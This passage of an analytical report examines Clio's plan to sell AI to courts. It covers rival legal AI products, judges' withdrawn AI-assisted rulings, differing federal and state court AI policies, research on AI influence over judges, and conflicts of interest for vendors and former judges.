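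Thomson Reuters' case against ROSS may matter just as much. ROSS had trained an AI system on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a decision. A federal court in Delaware ruled for Thomson Reuters in 2025, and ROSS appealed. Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025) describes a brief in which six research platforms argued that copyright does not protect headnotes and that training on them was fair use in any case. While the ruling stands, a competitor cannot safely train on Westlaw's summaries, so Clio has another reason to value the annotations that came with vLex.

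### The AI companies enter the legal market

Clio also faces competition from the companies that make the language models. Anthropic released a legal version of Claude in May 2026, and Google released a legal product in August. OpenAI launched Astra for Law, a GPT-6 model adapted to legal work, on 17 September, just before McCormack's hiring became public. The launch included 26 new ChatGPT plugins from legal technology companies, according to Ambrogi (2026), in *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal*.

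Microsoft joined them on 15 October with Copilot for Legal, which can draft memos and build case chronologies inside Word and related tools. Ambrogi (2026) points out in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* that Microsoft has an advantage because lawyers already use Word. Many judges also use it. A court that already pays for Microsoft's software could add a summarising tool without its staff having to learn a new program or its technology office having to approve a new company.

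These products were made for lawyers, and none of the four launches was specifically for courts. The AI companies also rely on partners for much of their legal material. Microsoft's partners for legal research include Bloomberg Law and Trellis, but not Clio. This reliance gives some support to Newton's argument that a model "can only take you so far" without legal knowledge and the context of the case. A general assistant may summarise a brief well, but it needs a current database and a citator to check whether the cases cited in the brief are still good law.

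Other companies can supply them too. Thomson Reuters is one of OpenAI's partners. Harvey, a legal AI company, announced in August that it would connect its software to docket data from PacerPro (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey and PacerPro Announce Partnership To Connect Docket Data*). That arrangement covers only a law firm's own litigation, but it shows that a competitor can get useful court data through a partnership instead of a $1 billion purchase.

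Courts could also try AI without legal technology companies at first. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, published five days before Clio announced its plan, argues that judges have an unsatisfactory choice of AI products. She recommends a secure test environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could try the leading models. This would hurt Clio if judges found the general models good enough, but help it if the tests revealed legal errors that a better database could prevent.

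### ClioCon and after

Clio held its 2026 conference in Boston on 26 and 27 October, about a month after the news of McCormack's hiring. More than 3,000 people came on the first day and another 8,500 watched online, Newton said. In his keynote, he introduced a document management system, a business phone system and an AI assistant that works across the platform. *Lawyers often slow to adopt new tech because they ‘ask hard questions’* (Mach, 2026) mentions no new products for courts.

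Newton discussed the push into the courts in an interview with Ambrogi at the conference, but press coverage of the event focused mainly on products for lawyers and a new brand. Taylor (2026), in *Legal tech giant undergoes major refresh*, wrote that Clio's influence now "spans" law firms, company legal departments, public institutions and the judicial system. This overstates Clio's influence in the judicial system, since its court business had announced two leaders and no product.

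Newton also announced that Clio had bought Page, which tracks legislation across the United States. Page records committee hearings as they happen and reports why lawmakers proposed a bill and what objections others raised. Judges sometimes consult that history when a statute's wording is unclear, so Page could eventually help judges as well as lawyers and lobbyists.

Page would need changes before it suited judges. Newton promoted it partly because it delivers information before the official records are available, which is valuable to a company trying to influence a bill. A judge interpreting the finished statute has no need to hurry and would want the official transcript.

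## Rules, errors and conflicts of interest when judges use AI

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew decisions that contained serious errors, and both later admitted that their staff had used generative AI. Any court Clio approaches will probably know about these cases. They show how AI errors get past a judge, and they help explain the conditions courts now place on AI.

### Two withdrawn decisions

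Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued the first decision on 30 June. Investors had accused the drug company CorMedix of misleading them about its efforts to get a treatment approved, and Neals refused to dismiss their lawsuit. A lawyer for the company then pointed out errors, including misattributed quotations, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals withdrew the opinion in July and issued a corrected one in late August, with the same result.

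Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued the second, a temporary restraining order, on 20 July. Such orders block an action while a court considers the dispute. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed its errors in a letter to the judge. The order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the statute, made factual statements the record did not support, and cited declarations by four people who appeared nowhere in the case.

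Wingate replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked for a correction. On 1 August he called the mistakes "clerical", and Grassley cites a Reuters report that Wingate would not explain them. Grassley wrote to both judges on 6 October to ask what had happened.

Neals (2025) answered that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, which broke the rules of his chambers and the law school. Wingate (2025) answered that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to pull together public information from the docket. Both judges said nobody had entered confidential material into the AI tools and an early draft had gone onto the docket by mistake before the usual review.

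This explanation is incomplete because neither judge said how an unreviewed draft came to be published as a court decision. In New Jersey, the faulty opinion stood for three weeks until the company's lawyer complained, and a litigant without a lawyer might never have noticed the errors.

Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI with a written one covering legal research and the drafting of opinions and orders. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, and his staff attach a Westlaw printout of each cited case.

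The printed copies would expose an invented case, but the errors Grassley listed in Wingate's order mostly concerned the parties, the witnesses and the facts. A second clerk would find those only by comparing the draft with the case file. Clio's large library of decisions can help detect false citations, but it can't show whether a witness exists, so Clio's software would also have to check each factual statement against the record.

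Neals distinguished drafting with generative AI from using common research tools, which he said inevitably have AI built in. His own citation checker uses AI. Under his ban, Clio could perhaps sell his chambers a better search tool, but not a tool that writes first drafts.

A ban also has to reach people who consider AI normal. Judge Allison Goddard warned in Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* that student assistants may have learned to write with generative AI and assume it is allowed. She has written guidelines for her chambers and uses AI herself for work that includes first drafts of orders.

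Errors can also come from outside the chambers. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that a Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in busy trial courts. A good citation checker would have helped there where a ban on AI in chambers would not.

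Scott Schlegel, a judge quoted in the same article, explained why these mistakes matter more than lawyers' mistakes: "When judges do it, it becomes the law." He was simplifying, since a trial court's decision does not bind other courts, but the people it applies to have to obey it until somebody corrects it.

### Federal guidance and its limits

Robert Conrad, the director of the federal courts' Administrative Office, sent Grassley the judges' answers with an account of the judiciary's work on AI. Conrad had set up a task force earlier in 2025, and it issued interim guidance to all federal judges and staff on 31 July (Conrad, 2025). The guidance came more than two months before Grassley's letters, so his inquiry did not prompt it.

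The task force cautioned judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases, and advised extreme caution with new legal questions. It recommended that users independently verify everything AI produces, and reminded both users and those who approve the tools that they are accountable for the result. It also said that users should consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom, and that courts should consider defining the tasks for which people may use locally approved tools.

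All of this guidance is advisory. A judge who uses AI to draft an opinion, checks it and tells nobody has followed the guidance if she considered disclosure. The courts declined to publish the document, so outsiders know it mainly from Conrad's summary. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Grassley called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" policies.

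Nearly a year later, the permanent policies were still not in place. The task force's chair, appeals judge Sidney Thomas, said in September 2026 that its 24 members had identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations, and that more would follow within a year. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA carried his remarks, first reported by Reuters, in *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026).

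Efforts to write formal court rules for AI have made less progress. Conrad had told Grassley about a proposed Rule 707, which would cover machine-learning evidence offered without an expert witness to explain it. By November 2026, officials were moving towards shelving the AI rulemaking project, partly because lawyers feared the burden and nobody could agree on how to define AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Rule 707 would not have governed what judges use in chambers, but the delay suggests that Clio should not expect a binding federal standard soon.

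For now, the rules depend heavily on the individual judge. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that in Jaitley and colleagues' survey of federal judges, about one in three allowed or encouraged AI in chambers, 20 percent formally prohibited it, nearly 18 percent discouraged it, and about one in four had no official policy. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas told MLex, in *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, that the 94 federal districts have, in effect, 94 independent technology departments.

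The AI uses that Thomas praised were modest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. In the previous year, people without lawyers filed 49 percent of its appeals. That court and two others also use AI to check whether appeal papers meet formal requirements. Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit said the software lets the clerk's office ask for a corrected version and does not reject appeals.

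### A sealed filing in four states

State courts are a bigger market with even less uniform rules. In November 2026 LawSites covered a 50-state survey of court AI policies and reported that states differ on whether they allow AI in the judiciary at all. It presented this as a problem for Clio. Clio has trademarked the phrase "judiciary-grade AI", which may stop competitors from using the phrase but does not certify that a product meets any state's rules.

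Suppose a judge's clerk in a custody case wants to use AI to condense a sealed 60-page psychological report on a child to two pages. The clerk's options depend on which state the court is in.

In New York, the clerk could use only a system that the courts manage. An October 2025 policy bars all judges and court employees from putting confidential or private information into any other generative AI program, even if the document containing it is public, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*. Clio would probably need to run its product inside the court system's own environment, or persuade the courts that a service running in Clio's environment counts as one they manage. Judges and supervisors could still forbid their staff to use it.

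In California, whether the clerk may use AI on the report depends on the county. The state's Judicial Council told each court that allows generative AI that it must adopt a policy keeping confidential information out of public AI systems. Most of the 58 trial courts allow AI, according to California Courts' *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (2026). In those counties, the clerk could not paste the report into a public chatbot, but might be able to use a secure product under contract if the local policy permits it. Clio would have to read each county's policy before selling to its court.

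Pennsylvania's Supreme Court adopted an interim policy for its judges and staff in 2025. The policy lets them use approved AI tools to summarise documents but bars them from entering non-public information into an unsecured system. The clerk would therefore need a tool that the court's leadership had approved and that kept the report confidential. McCormack discussed these terms on the American Arbitration Association's podcast episode *Can Judges Use AI?*

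*Oyez Oyez AI* describes an order that the Arkansas Supreme Court proposed in early 2025 against exposing internal court data to generative AI. If the order took effect as proposed, the clerk would have to summarise the report herself, however secure Clio's servers were. Arizona instead amended its rules to let courts test AI outside their live work. Clio could demonstrate its product there on an invented report before asking for access to a real one.

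The District of Columbia courts' policy of July 2025, described in D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*, separates "sequestered" AI systems from "nonsequestered" ones. This is more useful than a list of approved brands, because the same company may sell both a public chatbot and a closed version for institutions.

None of these policies lets AI decide the custody case for the judge, but they differ in how much it can help her draft the decision. Pennsylvania allows AI to prepare first drafts of documents such as memos. California's binding rule covers court staff, but it covers judges only for work outside deciding cases. When judges decide cases, a separate standard applies, which is guidance rather than a binding rule.

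Disclosure rules are even weaker. California courts have to tell the public about AI use only when a finished work consists entirely of AI output, so the requirement no longer applies if a judge rewrites one paragraph of an AI draft. A parent who loses custody could read the decision without learning that AI wrote most of it.

New York's court system requires all judges and employees to take an initial AI course and continue training. Yet Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* reported in June 2026 that the National Center for State Courts knew of no state that required AI training for judges. The centre may not have counted a court system's internal policy as a state requirement. California did not address training when it told its courts to write AI policies. Michigan ethics authorities have said that judges must keep up with new technology, which leaves judges to work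 out how.

A national law might not make these policies uniform. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to prevent "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" on AI, but the New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* argues that even a national framework could not resolve every question about deciding cases. Clio will probably need to let each court change its product's settings, so that courts in Arkansas can turn off features that Pennsylvania allows.

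### How models decide and how drafts persuade

Courts restrict AI drafting partly because they fear that the draft will influence the judge. Evidence of such influence is limited, and the best-known experiment on AI judging tests how a model decides by itself, not how its draft affects a judge.

For *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The human judges responded to sympathy but not detectably to precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse. Prompts meant to make it behave more like a human judge had little effect.

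If judges are supposed to ignore a defendant's charm and follow precedent, the model did better. But the law often requires judges to use discretion, and a tenant asking for two more weeks to move might prefer a judge who notices her circumstances. The experiment also used one unusual case and a model that is now several generations old, so it is weak evidence of how a current product would handle an eviction.

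The closest evidence of influence on humans involves numbers. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled high proposed about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled low, even though they knew the dice had nothing to do with the case.

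*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2023) found much less influence in a real court. The trial covered nearly 1,900 people arrested in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly selected cases, the judge received a computer-generated score of the person's risk before deciding on release. The scores had little overall effect on the decisions. Judges may resist a score alone more easily than a well-written opinion that already cites the evidence, but a written opinion also gives them more to check. Neither experiment can show how strongly an AI draft would affect a particular court's judges.

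A court could use its own closed cases to test how well judges catch mistakes in AI drafts. It could put a known mistake in some of the drafts, such as an omitted defence or a citation to an overruled case, and count how many the judges catch under normal time pressure. Clio would have reason to welcome the test if its drafts made mistakes easy to see.

Besides making mistakes, AI can expose a judge to information and influences that the parties have had no chance to rebut, as five judges and a computer scientist warn in *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025). Lawyers can answer each other's bad arguments, but they can't answer one that appears only in a private AI memo unless the judge shows it to both sides.

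Some judges who adopted AI early told the National Center for State Courts in interviews that they use it to draft only after they have reached their own decision, according to Law360. This protects their independence better than a promise to review the draft carefully, but it saves less time because they still have to read the papers and decide.

### One company for lawyers and judges

Clio also sells AI for research, drafting and case strategy to law firms whose lawyers will appear before its court customers. Members of the Florida Bar get it free, and Clio hopes eventually to offer free access to every practising lawyer in the country, according to Xira. If Clio succeeds with both lawyers and courts, the judge and the lawyers on one or both sides will be using its software in many cases.

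In the invented drywall dispute, Carver's lawyer might write her brief in Clio Work while the judge's clerk uses Clio's court product to summarise it. Clio must keep Carver's private notes from the judge and the judge's searches from Carver. Even a search without a name attached could be useful to the other side. If Carver's lawyer learned that someone in that courthouse had just spent an hour on cases about waiving written change orders, she would know to raise her settlement offer.

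Clio could keep the two products in separate systems and let the court hold the encryption keys, so Clio's staff could not read the court's documents without permission. It could log every time an employee opens court data, give the logs to the court, and delete queries after a short period. The contract would also have to rule out less obvious uses of the data, such as including judges' searches in statistics that Clio sells to litigators.

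Judges' search results also need protection from lawyers' influence. If the software learns from users' clicks, lawyers would affect the rankings most because they greatly outnumber judges. Firms that file thousands of debt cases would click far more often than tenants' lawyers, so the cases those firms prefer could gradually rise in a judge's results. Clio could prevent this by excluding lawyers' clicks from the court product's rankings, and could let an outside auditor check this by running the same searches in the court and lawyer products.

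A lawyer and a judge who use the same database can also make the same mistake. Suppose a citator misses 5 percent of overruled cases, an invented figure. Both would miss the same overruled case about once in 20 times if they used Clio's citator, but about once in 400 if they used two unrelated ones. A court could avoid this by checking important citations with another company's product, though it would have to pay for both.

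Lawyers may also want to buy the software their judge uses, hoping it will favour briefs written with it in its summaries. Clio could gain sales this way without its staff promising anything improper. A court could forbid Clio to mention it as a customer in advertisements to lawyers, and require that the summarising tool be available to everyone or to no litigant.

Clio's competitors have similar conflicts. Judges and lawyers have both used Westlaw for decades, and Thomson Reuters now offers judges a separate CoCounsel homepage so that they need not "make do" with lawyers' tools. A separate homepage is helpful, but the data and rankings behind it may still be shared. Learned Hand avoids the most direct conflict by selling only to courts, although the AI companies whose models it uses also serve lawyers. The judiciary-run test environment that Martin proposes would avoid favouring any seller,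 at least while judges compare models.

An AI assistant can also handle more sensitive information than a law library. A library's owner may learn what a judge searched for, but an assistant can process sealed reports, the judge's notes and drafts of her opinion.

Clio has not said whether its planned product line for judges will also have separate data, rankings and staff. Arredondo told LawNext that he wants to build and test against the real court filings in Docket Alarm. Those filings come from court dockets, so using them would not require any law firm's private files, but Clio would have to show that its developers keep the filings and the private files separate.

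Clio is also a litigant, as in its dispute with ROSS. A judge hearing that case would have an obvious reason not to use Clio's product for it. Courts have had a similar problem for years with Thomson Reuters, which sues people in courts that subscribe to Westlaw.

### What a former chief justice may sell

McCormack's appointment adds a personal conflict to Clio's commercial ones, because some of the people she will sell to are former colleagues. There is no public evidence that she has done anything improper, and the ethics rules that people usually associate with former judges do not seem to cover this job.

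Codes of judicial conduct mainly bind judges in office, and McCormack left the bench at the end of 2022. The American Bar Association's model rule for former judges, which states have adopted in various forms, bars a lawyer from representing somebody in a matter that the lawyer handled personally and substantially as a judge, unless everyone involved consents. For example, a former judge could not represent one side in a divorce she had been hearing without that consent. The rule does not cover selling software to a court, because the seller is not representing a client in a case she handled as a judge.

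Other restrictions may apply, since some governments make former officials wait before doing business with their old offices, and some regulate contact between sellers and officials while a contract is open for bids. Whether these rules cover a former Michigan justice selling to courts almost four years after leaving the court depends on the state and the contract. It would be easiest to find out whether she and Clio have agreed to their own limits. In its announcement, Clio presented her relationships as an advantage and mentioned no limits on using them.

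McCormack can probably meet a chief justice, demonstrate a product, speak at a judges' conference and help Clio answer a public request for bids. It would be riskier for her to help a court write the requirements for a contract that Clio then bids on, or to call a former colleague while the court is comparing offers. Public purchasing rules commonly restrict both, though their details vary.

The judges who buy from Clio have the clearer duties. The federal code of conduct tells judges not to lend the prestige of their office to advance private interests, and state codes have similar rules. A chief justice who likes Clio's product can buy it, but should think carefully before praising it in a sales video. Judges also have to avoid letting friendships influence official decisions, including decisions about contracts.

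Conflicts of interest would be hardest to manage in Michigan, where the Supreme Court already uses Learned Hand and some current justices served with McCormack. If Clio competed for that contract, those justices could disclose the connection and leave the choice to others. The court could also test both products on the same closed cases and remove the companies' names before staff scored the results. If staff did not know which product was Clio's, McCormack's reputation could not affect their scores.

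If McCormack still sits on the National Center for State Courts' AI Council, she could be helping courts decide what to demand from AI sellers while working for one. The simplest solution would be for her to step down from the council. Otherwise, the council could keep her out of discussions about purchasing and standards.

Similar questions apply to the arbitration association. McCormack knows its prices, its plans and how the AI Arbitrator performs, and Clio has made her responsible for customers that are dispute resolution organisations. A confidentiality agreement with the association would be normal, but neither organisation has described one.

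Courts will arguably get safer software because McCormack took the job. She has signed opinions and managed the people who draft them, so she understands how an early draft can leave a judge's chambers by accident. She could insist that Clio's software clearly mark every draft and block filing until the judge has approved that exact version. A developer who had never worked in a court might focus on improving citations and overlook these safeguards.

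She also tests AI herself. On her podcast, she described asking Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT the same legal questions, choosing ones with clear answers she already knew. This is the right method, and many software buyers never try it, but a few questions from one expert cannot establish an error rate.

Her job description weakens this argument, because Arredondo controls the product and McCormack has to find customers for it. Her experience will protect courts only if she can delay a sale when the software is not ready and Clio accepts the lost revenue.
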